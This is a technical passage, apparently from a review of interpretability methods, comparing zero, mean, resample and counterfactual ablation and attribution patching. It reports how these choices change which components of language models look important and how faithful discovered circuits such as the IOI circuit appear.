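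The opposite error occurs when the current activation lies on a flat stretch. If a were 1, its gradient would be 0 and it would get no credit under any replacement, even though changing it to 7 would raise the output by 8. Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in attention, where weights close to 0 or 1 hardly respond to small changes. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. They also found misses where a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. A small error in either effect can then make the estimated total far too small.

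Nanda found that the approximation worked well for the outputs of individual heads but badly for the whole residual stream. One reason is a normalisation step, which rescales the stream to a standard length before other parts of the network use it. Making the final residual stream longer or shorter therefore has almost no effect, and the gradient along the stream's direction is essentially zero. Attribution patching would then assign almost no effect to replacing that stream with zeros, even though this erases everything the model has computed.

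For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak relationship between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27). Recent work has looked for cheap corrections:

- *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to the curvature of h and estimates it with one extra calculation. This relies on the network being smooth. In the example above, the curvature at a = 5 is zero, so the correction would leave the wrong estimate of 10 unchanged.
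- *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components carried 80% of the error in GPT-2. A component's error on one set of prompts also predicted its error on another, so exact measurements of a few components can remove much of it.
- *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports close estimates at the model's readout position from gradients computed halfway between the two activations, which amounts to a different one-point version of the integral.

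### Where the correspondence fails

A baseline for integrated gradients is a complete input, such as an all-black image, whereas an ablation usually replaces one component and leaves the others unchanged. Li and Janson point out that internal activations are often deterministically related, since the network computes all of them from the same input. If head 9.9 receives its activation from a prompt about Alice, later layers get "Alice" from that head and "Mary" and "John" from the others. There may be no prompt that produces this mixed set of activations, whereas a photograph with a grey square in it is still a possible image, even though neighbouring pixels are correlated. Li and Janson separate the harm done by such misleading information from the harm done by losing the original information.

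*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) avoids the contradiction by keeping the baseline at the input. It measures how much of the input's attribution flows through each internal neuron as the image changes from the baseline to the original. At every step, all the activations come from a single image. But this measures a neuron's share in that change, not what the network would do without the neuron.

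Ablating one component, such as a head, can also change later components that the researcher wants to score, whereas removing a pixel leaves the other pixels unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding from *The Hydra Effect* that later components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. The effects of separate ablations therefore need not add up to the total, unlike integrated gradients attributions over a whole input, which always do.

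The meaning of zero depends on the component. A neuron with a ReLU activation function outputs 0 whenever its input is negative, and a sparse latent is 0 on most inputs. For both, zero is an ordinary value meaning "not active", which makes it a better stand-in for absence than a black pixel. An attention head, by contrast, normally writes something to the residual stream at every position, because its output comes from a weighted sum whose weights always add up to 1. Later layers may depend on that output.

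It is also harder to judge whether an activation is empty than whether an image is. Anyone can see that a black image contains no dog, but nobody can tell by looking at a vector of 768 numbers whether it is empty. This difference is smaller than it seems, because an image that looks empty to a person may not be empty to the network. Picard and colleagues found that classifiers confidently assigned most supposedly neutral images to some class.

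There is a good argument that the parallel is superficial. Any method that compares a function at two points produces a difference that can be approximated by (a − r) times a gradient, so the shared formula is little evidence that the two fields have the same problem. Their aims also differ. Input attribution divides a prediction among features and needs a neutral starting point, which patching with matched prompts doesn't need. Nanda expects many circuits to be active on an IOI prompt, including some that recognise English and others that reflect how common each name is. A second prompt that differs only in the names holds most of these constant. On this view, the choice of r sets the research question, much as the choice of control condition does in an experiment.

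This argument works well for counterfactual ablation, as long as the researcher claims only to have found what distinguishes the two prompts. It is weaker for zero, mean and resample ablation, which researchers often use to say how important a component is in general. That claim requires defining what it means for the component to be absent, and the worked example shows that three reasonable definitions can give different rankings. The formula's consequences, including the zero score when a equals r, carry over from images to activations, but experimental results about particular baselines don't, because they depend on what photographs and image classifiers are like. For example, uniform noise did well as a baseline for images, but that is no reason to expect noise to work well for attention heads.

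## Does the choice of ablation change which components look important?

The numbers in the two-component example guarantee that the rankings differ, but rankings might agree more closely in real networks. Several groups have tested this by running different ablations on the same components. The most complete comparison uses GPT-2 small and the IOI task.

### Every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small

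Li and Janson ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers separately. They measured the loss gap, in their study the average KL divergence between the outputs of the intact and ablated models. For counterfactual ablation, they took each activation from a copy of the prompt with random, unrelated names. They also searched for what they call the optimal constant, the constant vector that gives the smallest loss gap.

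| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal constant's gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over prompts with unrelated names | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

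The sizes of the effects differ greatly. For the median component, zero ablation appears about nine times as harmful as replacing it with the optimal constant, mean ablation about three times, and resample ablation between five and six times. All four are total ablations and remove the same information about the prompt, so the differences must come from the replacement's other effects on later layers.

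The choice of ablation matters whenever a researcher uses a fixed threshold, for example by calling a head important if ablating it raises the loss by more than 0.01. At the same threshold, zero ablation will usually identify many more heads as important than ablation with the optimal constant.

The average gap under counterfactual ablation is more than eight times the average under optimal constant ablation, but the two gaps are nearly equal for the median component. A few components must therefore have very large gaps under counterfactual ablation. These are probably components that carry the names, because the altered prompt makes them pass on the wrong names instead of no names.

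The choice of ablation changes the order of components less than the sizes of their scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the components in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. As a rough guide, if the scores are bell-shaped, two methods with a rank correlation of 0.59 order 29% of all pairs of components differently. At 0.83 the figure is 18%, and for unrelated rankings it is about 50%. Switching from zero to counterfactual ablation should therefore reorder many components, and switching from mean or resample ablation should reorder fewer.

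The table doesn't show that the zero ranking is wrong, because counterfactual ablation is not a ground truth. Li and Janson consider it the best of the earlier methods at isolating the effect of lost information, but it is a partial ablation, so it may leave some of that information in place. The correlations might also change if the logit difference replaced the KL divergence.

The reference set made little difference in this experiment. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts gave nearly the same results as averaging over prompts with three unrelated names, even though only the ordinary prompts repeat a name. However, this comparison is averaged over all 156 components, so it could hide a larger difference in the few heads that detect the repetition.

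A rank correlation also gives the bottom of the list as much weight as the top, but researchers mostly care about the top, which may be more stable. *Beyond Importance* (2026) studies how GPT-2 small recalls facts, using 500 pairs of prompts and 24 groups of components. The first MLP layer ranked highest whether the researchers replaced activations with those from the other prompt, with zeros or with means. This shows only that one very influential component keeps its rank.

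### Differences in procedure

Two researchers who both report zero ablation may have ablated different token positions. Li and Janson left the first position untouched because it holds a padding token that is the same in every prompt. Heads often attend to this position when no other token gives a strong signal, so overwriting it would disturb the network without removing any information about the prompt.

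For mean ablation, they averaged activations over 20,000 prompts, separately at each position. When prompts differ in length, the last position may exist only in the longest prompt, so the "mean" there is that prompt's own activation. They therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. In resample ablation, the other prompt may be too short to supply an activation for every position, so they padded short prompts on the left, after trying several other ways to align the prompts.

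A mistake in the code can matter more than any of these choices. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that was supposed to zero single heads in GPT-2 small. Each attention layer in this model joins the vectors from its 12 heads end to end, then multiplies the result by an output matrix that mixes them. The program zeroed a head-sized slice of the output after this multiplication, so it removed a small part of every head's contribution and left most of the intended head in place.

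Huang compared this version with a correct one, which zeroes the slice before the multiplication. The task was to copy the last word of a repeated four-word sequence. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057 across all 144 heads, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The same thing happened in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model.

Even the correct version gives some reason to be cautious about zero ablation. Four of its top five heads are in the first two layers. On copying examples that Huang had not used to select them, zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. But zeroing them also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to addition problems by about 0.27, although the model never got an addition problem right. In a larger rerun, the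 difference between the tasks was no bigger than random heads might produce. Some of the measured importance may therefore be general disruption. Mean or resample ablation could help check this, but Huang ran neither.

### One head and one latent in Gemma-2-2B

A blog post from May 2026 describes a case in which changing the ablation reverses the conclusion. Its author, a hobbyist, trained an SAE with about 16,000 latents on the residual stream just after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters.

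The author then looked for latents involved in induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The tests used 2,000 artificial sequences, called probes. Each contains a random prefix, two tokens A and B, a short gap, and then A again, so that B is the natural continuation. One latent responded much more to these probes than to matched control sequences. On ordinary text, it fires at the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase.

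To find out which head drives this latent, the author ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time and recorded the change in the latent's activation:

| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the main source of the latent's activation under zero ablation, but no head in the table supports that activation under mean ablation. The author concluded that the zero-ablation result was an artifact. On this explanation, head outputs were never exactly zero during training, so setting one to zero made the model behave unpredictably, whereas mean ablation kept the activations within their normal range.

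The mean-ablation result may be the misleading one, because the author took the mean over the probes, which all contain a repeated token. If head 3 signals the repetition, that signal is part of its average output, so mean ablation preserves it.

Mean ablation can hide a large contribution. Suppose head 3 adds 4 to the latent on one probe and 6 on another, and the rest of the network adds 4 on both. The latent's activations are 8 and 10, with an average of 9. Zeroing the head leaves 4 on both probes, so the average falls by 56%. Mean ablation makes the head add 5 on both probes, which gives 9 and 9, so the average doesn't change. The same cancellation occurs for any head if the latent responds linearly and the researcher averages the effect over the inputs that supplied the mean.

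How far this applies depends on how the author computed the mean. The published code appears to use one vector per head at every token position. If that vector is an average over all positions, it includes tokens where nothing has repeated, so less of the repetition signal would survive at the final token. The lack of any fall under mean ablation would then suggest that head 3 adds a similar amount at every token and does not detect repetition. Head 3 would still contribute, because the latent would be much weaker without it.

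Two other details also count against the author's explanation. The SAE reads the residual stream at the end of the same layer, so only normalisation, one MLP layer and the SAE's encoder can react to the missing head. Also, zeroing head 2 did almost nothing, while mean ablation, which is supposed to be gentler, raised the latent by 14%. The MLP layer could still have reacted unusually, but the results in the table can be explained without that.

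Mean ablation can still detect some effects in this setup. A different latent, which responds to parallel phrasing, fell by about 30% under both ablations of head 6. Latent activations are not linear, because the encoder sets all but the 100 strongest to zero at each token. If a head's variation pushes a latent into the top 100 on some probes, mean ablation can lower that latent's average activation. The possible drop from this is smaller for a latent that fires on nearly every probe.

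A better test would take the mean over sequences without a repeated token, such as the matched controls. The original IOI study took the same precaution. Resampling from those controls would also help, but the author did not run resample ablation. The evidence covers one layer of one model, and the percentages come from a single run. This evidence shows that a claim about a head can depend on the ablation, but it does not establish which ablation was right.

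### Random neurons and the most common value

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama tested another replacement value, the one that a neuron takes most often. A neuron here is a single number in the vector that a head computes before the output matrix. They divided each neuron's range of activations into narrow bins and used the midpoint of the fullest bin, a method they call peak ablation.

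They reason that a neuron may have a resting value and depart from it only when the input contains something relevant. If so, replacing the neuron's activation with its most common value should disturb the network less than replacing it with a mean shifted by rare, large activations. Most of the neurons they plotted had a roughly symmetric distribution centred on zero, so the peak and the mean were both close to zero. A minority had two peaks or a centre away from zero.

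They chose neurons at random and ablated them in steps of 10% until none were left, with three random seeds. The models were two text generators (OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B), RoBERTa Large, which fills in masked words, and ViT Base, which classifies images. With half of the neurons ablated, the percentage of correct predictions was:

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base |
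|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resample (best version) | 29.9 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three text models, but only slightly less than mean ablation. In the image model, the differences between peak, mean and zero ablation were well within the variation between seeds. The ranking of the methods also changed with the amount ablated. At 90%, RoBERTa's accuracy was 11.2% with zero ablation and 6.4% with peak ablation, and resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss.

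Resampling looks bad in this table partly because its reference set consisted of random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels rather than ordinary texts and photographs. When Li and Janson resampled from other IOI prompts, the average loss gap was slightly smaller than for zero ablation.

Pochinkov and colleagues ablated random neurons, so they measured how much damage each method does, not which neurons look important under it. A method that does less damage isn't necessarily better for measuring importance, since leaving every activation unchanged would do no damage at all.

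### Checking ablations against the weights

All the comparisons so far set one ablation against another. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, also used a measure that removes nothing. They hold all the weights outside a head fixed and make many small random changes to the weights inside it, favouring changes that keep the loss low. The score is proportional to the average rise in loss:

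score = constant × (average loss with altered weights − original loss)

A high score means the model works well only if the head's weights are set precisely. The head keeps working in slightly altered form, so there is no replacement value to choose.

They applied this measure and three ablations to a transformer with two layers of eight heads, no MLP layers and about 3 million parameters. For resample ablation, they shifted the activations along a batch of 25 texts, so that each text received its neighbour's activations. They repeated the measurements throughout training.

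The curves for zero, mean and resample ablation had mostly the same shape. The main exception was head 3 in the second layer. Its importance under zero ablation reached a local peak early in training, around when the model finished learning common word sequences, but neither mean nor resample ablation showed this peak. The later layers may have relied for a while on the head's average output, which mean and resample ablation largely preserve. A researcher with only the zero result might instead conclude that the head had a temporary role at that stage.

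At the end of training, resample ablation and the weight-based measure gave nearly the same ranking of the heads. The researchers took this as evidence for resampling, but they used mean ablation by default because they found the practical differences small.

The agreement is only modest support for resampling. The weight-based score measures how much information a head's weights hold, so a head that carries out a simple rule can score low and still be important to the model. With 16 heads in a tiny model, some agreement could also be luck. The two approaches also disagreed about individual heads. The ablations singled out one head in the first layer that the weight-based score grouped with its neighbours, while the weight-based score distinguished one of the two induction heads more clearly than the ablations did.

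### Larger and newer models

Recent comparisons use much larger models, but most are narrower in scope. The researchers choose a set of components with one method and then ablate that set in different ways. This shows whether the set still looks important under another ablation, but not whether they would have chosen the same components using that ablation.

Zero and mean ablation often agree on which components are important. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Removing them lowered performance by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of problems. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

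Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using mean activations over altered versions of the prompts instead of zeros. They ablated the heads and MLP layers chosen for one task and measured accuracy on the same task or another. Across 180 combinations of models and tasks, the accuracy drops under the two ablations correlated at 0.97. For sets of individual neurons, the correlation was lower, at 0.86 or 0.80 depending on how they chose the neurons.

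A high correlation still allows differences in particular cases. One of their measures is how much more accuracy a model loses from ablating a task's own neurons than from ablating a random set of the same size. For one way of choosing neurons, switching from zero to mean ablation reduced this extra loss in two Llama models from just under half of the original accuracy to a little over a third. The correlation also comes from whole sets of components, and ablating some of these sets probably does severe damage under any replacement, so it is weak evidence about the ranking of single heads.

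Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared three ablations in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model more than 200 times the size of GPT-2 small. For each of 46 tasks, they used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons. They then ablated these neurons and tested the model on other tasks in the same area. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

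| Area | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Counterfactual ablation did the most damage in every area, up to eight times as much as mean ablation. Han and colleagues expected this because counterfactual ablation pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Their selection method also favours it, since their version of attribution patching estimates the effect of exactly this kind of replacement.

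Zero ablation did more damage than mean ablation to language and physical reasoning, but less to formal and social reasoning. The order of the areas also changed, with formal reasoning damaged most under counterfactual and mean ablation and language damaged most under zero ablation.

The paper's main conclusion held under all three methods. Ablating a task's neurons always harmed related tasks more than unrelated ones, but the size of the difference varied. Ablating language neurons harmed other language tasks 49 times as much as tasks in other areas under counterfactual ablation, 12 times as much under zero ablation and 10 times as much under mean ablation. The evidence that specialised neurons exist is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one estimate of how specialised they are.

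In preliminary experiments on reasoning models, *Thinking Sparks!* found that the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. The researchers used zero ablation instead, and interpret a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the head's complete output, including its constant part. A clearer separation between groups under zero ablation could reflect differences in those constant parts as well as in what the heads compute.

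*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the choice of replacement value changes which neurons are selected. On arithmetic problems in Qwen2-7B, the researchers first replaced each neuron's activation with its average at the same token position. They then used the observed activation closest to the neuron's overall average, so that every replacement was a value the neuron actually takes. The second method identified fewer neurons as carrying a rule.

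They found a much larger change when they used a gradient estimate instead of exact ablation. Of the 50 neurons with the largest exact effects, 42 were in layers 3 and 4. Of the 50 neurons with the highest gradient-based scores, none were in those layers and 37 were in layer 27. Researchers often rely on gradient estimates for very large models, so errors of this kind add to any effect of the choice of ablation.

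### What carries over from small models

The large differences in size carry over from GPT-2 small to the newer Qwen2.5-32B, at least between counterfactual ablation and the other methods, but the particular ratios do not. Zero ablation had a larger average gap than mean ablation in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen2.5-32B the order depended on the task, and in Llama-3.1-8B the two were about equal. Using Li and Janson's percentages to correct zero-ablation results from another model would therefore be a mistake.

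The finding about rankings is less certain for large models. Testing it would require ranking every head and MLP layer individually under each ablation and comparing the full lists, as Li and Janson did with 156 components. The studies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B tested preselected sets instead. Their agreement on broad conclusions gives some support to claims about sets of components, but a claim that a particular head matters most would still need to be tested separately.

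A researcher can easily do part of that check by measuring the component's average activation before running any ablation. If the average is close to zero, zero and mean ablation should give nearly the same result, as they did for b in the worked example. If it is large, the researcher has to decide whether the constant part of the output counts as part of the component's role.

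## Does the choice of ablation also change how good a circuit looks?

A circuit is a claim that a few of a network's components carry out a behaviour and the others contribute little to it. To grade a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare the output with that of the full model. The closer the two outputs, the more faithful the circuit. The IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, so grading it means ablating the other 118 at once.

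Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's and reported that the circuit recovers 87%. Several later studies use a formula from Marks and colleagues:

faithfulness = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

Here m is the metric, C the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the "empty circuit", a model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 means it matches the full model. Scores can fall outside this range.

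The replacement value affects a circuit's score because it helps decide which components enter the circuit, stands in for everything outside the circuit during the test, and sets the zero point of the scale. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5 and the circuit's is 2. Under mean ablation, the empty circuit should have no preference between the names, giving a logit difference of 0, so faithfulness is 2/3.5, or 57%. If counterfactual ablation swaps the names, the empty circuit behaves like the full model on the other prompt, with a logit difference of −3.5. Faithfulness is then 5.5/7, or 79%, for the same circuit output. Similarly, in deletion tests on images, a saliency map could score well just because its baseline matched the replacement pixels.

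### Six choices in every test

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a procedure by six choices and found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same one. The table shows these choices for Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit and for ACDC, an automatic circuit-search algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023).

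| Choice | Options | IOI study | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Heads and MLP layers, neurons, SAE latents | Heads | Heads and MLP layers |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes (paths during the search) | Edges |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, noise, another prompt's activation | Mean | Another prompt's activation |
| Token positions | All, or only specified ones | Specified | All |
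| Direction | Damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one | Damage | Damage |
| Target | The circuit or everything outside it | Outside | Outside |

A node is a component, and ablating it changes what every later component receives from it. An edge is a connection between two components, and ablating it changes only what the later one receives from the earlier one. Edge ablation is therefore the stricter test of a circuit specified connection by connection.

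### The IOI circuit's score

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges but scored it by ablating nodes, so connections between two circuit heads stayed intact even when the hypothesis did not include them. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose to well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because edge ablation matches the original hypothesis most closely.

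Other changes also moved the score:

- Replacing the means with activations from individual prompts lowered it. The drop was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ablating every token position, instead of only those outside the specified circuit, lowered it.
- Averaging over more prompts to compute the means raised it steadily. The original study used about seven prompts per sentence template.
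- Prompts in which the repeated name comes first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", scored higher than prompts in which it comes second.

The effects of resampling and of the number of prompts may have the same cause. A mean over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which can push the model towards particular answers. Resampling is the extreme case, since it uses a single prompt.

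A circuit's score also depends on whether you divide before or after averaging. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Dividing the averages gives 3/3, or 100%. Averaging the two percentages, 200% and 80%, gives 140%. On the real prompts, Miller and colleagues also got much higher scores by averaging percentages. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which happens when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Dividing the averages is less sensitive to such cases, so the original calculation is defensible, but it hides how badly the circuit matches the model on many prompts.

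Wang and colleagues might have trusted their circuit less or included other edges if they had used a different procedure. The 87% is correct for one test, but it can't be compared directly with a faithfulness score from another study.

### Circuits for sports facts and docstrings

Miller and colleagues found the most extreme change in a circuit that Nanda and colleagues had identified in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model. The model reads a prompt such as "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of" and must choose between football, baseball and basketball. The circuit did far better under mean ablation than under resampling, where its accuracy was 0%.

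The zero point, which is the fully ablated model's score, also changes. The model gets about 33% right when every component is mean-ablated, as it would by guessing, but 0% when every component is resampled. In this kind of resampling, called counterfactual ablation, the replacement prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, and the fully ablated model answers that prompt. If the researchers had drawn the other athlete at random from all three sports, about a third of the draws would have had the right sport, and the fully ablated model would probably have scored about 33% again. The 0% therefore reflects how they chose the second prompt as well as the switch from means to single activations.

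Miller and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues wanted to find where in the model factual recall happens, and didn't claim to have found the full circuit. The circuit's 0% accuracy on its own therefore doesn't contradict the claim about location.

A third circuit, in a small model with four attention layers, predicts the next argument in a Python function's documentation. Its discoverers specified edges and token positions but tested the circuit by resampling whole nodes at all positions. When edges were ablated instead, it scored much better with mean ablation than with resampling. Its score fell considerably when activations were left intact only at the specified positions, which suggests that relevant computation also happens at other positions.

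### Does the ablation determine the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not define a single best circuit and that "the ablation partly determines the task." On the IOI task, zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the components that work this out. Mean ablation over similar prompts supplies this information, so the circuit only needs the components that choose the right name.

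They illustrate this with a transformer whose weights a program called Tracr compiled from a known algorithm. At each position, the transformer outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head in the second layer, carries only information about position. That information is the same in every prompt, so resampling the edge changes nothing and makes it look unnecessary. Zero ablation makes the same edge look essential because it destroys the information. Both results are correct. Even with the algorithm fully known, the researcher has to decide whether working out the position is part of the task.

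Readers of the paper have replied that the reference distribution matters most. A mean over ordinary web text would also remove most of the information that an IOI prompt calls for a name, so the circuit would have to reproduce the whole behaviour, much as it does under zero ablation. "Mean ablation" therefore doesn't define the circuit's task until the researcher says which inputs are averaged.

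On this view, mean and resample ablation both approximate the same quantity. Let g(c, r) be the output when the circuit's activations are c and all other activations are r. The quantity is the average of g(c, r) over many draws of r. A single resampled prompt gives one term of that average. Mean ablation computes g(c, average r), which can differ from that average because networks are nonlinear.

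The reply is mostly right about what information an ablation removes. It explains the edge that carries position, and part of the result for sports facts. It doesn't explain why the means and the resampled activations in the IOI test gave different scores, since both came from the same kind of prompt. A single draw also pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer, whereas a mean over many prompts largely avoids this. Researchers therefore need to specify both the reference distribution and how they use it.

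### Finding circuits with zeros or corrupted prompts

The choice also affects automated searches for circuits. ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each component, it replaces one incoming connection at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt, measures how much the KL divergence from the full model rises, and permanently removes the connection if the rise is below a threshold. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of these connections. In one run on the Greater-Than task, where the model has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which belonged to a circuit that researchers had found by hand.

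Conmy and colleagues repeated their experiments with zeros instead of corrupted activations and compared the results with known circuits across many thresholds. In the table, a score of 1 means that ACDC perfectly separated the known circuit's edges from the others, and 0.5 is about what random guessing would give.

| Known circuit | Corrupted activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 |
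| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Tracr, fraction of "x" | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Tracr, reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 |

Zero ablation did worse than corrupted activations on all three circuits in trained language models, but it did perfectly on both compiled models. On the docstring task, the same threshold gave a circuit of 98 edges with corrupted activations and 177 with zeros. The larger circuit was also much less faithful, with a KL divergence of 3.35 compared with 0.67 for the smaller one.

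Miller and colleagues attribute the results for the compiled models to the reference circuits, which contained every edge needed under zero ablation, including edges that only carry position. A search with corrupted prompts can't find such edges unless the prompts also scramble the positions. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement in the search as in defining the reference circuits, and ablated edges throughout, ACDC and two other search algorithms all recovered the circuits perfectly.

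The same reasoning may explain part of the advantage of corrupted activations on the language tasks. The researchers who found those circuits by hand had mostly patched in activations from other prompts, so a search that does the same is more likely to recover them. The table can't show which replacement finds the true circuit, because each reference circuit depends on the replacement used to find it. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

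Zeros also did better on induction, the task of completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". Conmy and colleagues had no reference circuit for this task, so they compared the KL divergence of circuits of different sizes. ACDC and both other algorithms generally got closer to the full model with zeros. This surprised the researchers, who expected zeros to be more destructive. They suggest that some components work against the right answer and that zeros disrupt these components more. But KL divergence is lower when a circuit matches the full model, including the influence of such components, so the explanation is incomplete.

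The lower divergence may also be misleading. Conmy and colleagues ran the searches on networks with scrambled weights, which can't perform induction. Under zero ablation, the other two algorithms still found "circuits" that matched these networks well. A search can therefore score well under zero ablation even when there is no real mechanism to find.

### Smaller circuits under mean ablation

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) used a similar search to shrink GPT-2 small. The search ablated one head or MLP layer at a time, starting from the last layer, and permanently removed it if the KL divergence rose by less than a threshold. Removal meant deleting the component under zero ablation, or replacing it with a constant vector under mean ablation.

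At the same threshold, zero ablation generally kept more components. On a task that requires predicting the last letter of an acronym ("The Chief Executive Officer (CE" is followed by "O"), zero ablation could remove only about 20% of the model's parameters, not counting the embeddings, before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation removed 33% with the model at 100% accuracy, leaving only two heads and all the MLP layers. Results with zero ablation also varied more between runs.

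García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that zeros are more likely to give later layers unfamiliar inputs. Miller and colleagues' claim offers another explanation. The constants come from prompts for the same task, so they can give the remaining components the information that an acronym is being formed. The two-head circuit then has less to compute than one that starts from zeros, which partly explains its small size.

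The mean-ablated models contained few false additions, but they also missed many of the heads that earlier researchers had found by hand. They included 20% of those heads for acronyms and 57% for IOI when the MLP layers stayed in place. García-Carrasco and colleagues think this is partly because the earlier researchers used other ablations. A head that looks important when its activation is swapped for one from another prompt may still be replaceable by its average activation.

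### A circuit's specificity under zeros and means

Li and Subramani examined two properties that faithfulness scores don't measure. Consistency is whether the same components appear in the circuits for different prompts of one task. Specificity is whether ablating a task's circuit harms that task more than ablating another task's circuit does. For each prompt, they built a circuit from the highest-scoring 10% of components or neurons, then kept the components or neurons that appeared for at least half of the prompts.

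Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent but not specific. With the main scoring method, the shared circuit covered 89% of a typical prompt's own circuit, compared with 4% for neurons. Neuron circuits were much more specific. The table gives the average specificity gap in percentage points, which is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated minus the average accuracy it loses when the other tasks' circuits are ablated. EAP-IG and RelP are gradient-based methods for scoring the units.

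| Circuits | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Switching from zero to mean ablation did not change the conclusion and made the contrast slightly larger. The differences between models changed more. Under EAP-IG, the gap for neurons was 43.5 points in Qwen3-4B and 19.9 in Llama-3.2-3B with zero ablation, and 44.1 and 32.2 points with mean ablation. The ratio between the two models' gaps therefore fell from more than 2 to about 1.4.

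This stability is good evidence for Li and Subramani's conclusion about specificity, but weaker evidence about faithfulness. They changed the replacement only when testing circuits, not when searching for them. They also ablated the circuits themselves, whereas a faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit, which is usually most of the network.

### How current benchmarks fix the ablation

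*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods that find circuits. It covers four kinds of task, including IOI and arithmetic, and models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. It pairs each prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt, whose activations replace everything outside the circuit. The paper's reason, which is close to Miller and colleagues' argument, is that the "counterfactual input defines the task to a large extent". For example, if the counterfactual prompt contains a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

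Mueller and colleagues also measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, so that the benchmark doesn't depend on a single size. They plot the results as a curve and compute two scores from it. The first is the area under the curve, which rewards circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the full model. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the full model. The IOI circuit's faithfulness of well over 100% under edge ablation would improve its first score but worsen its second.

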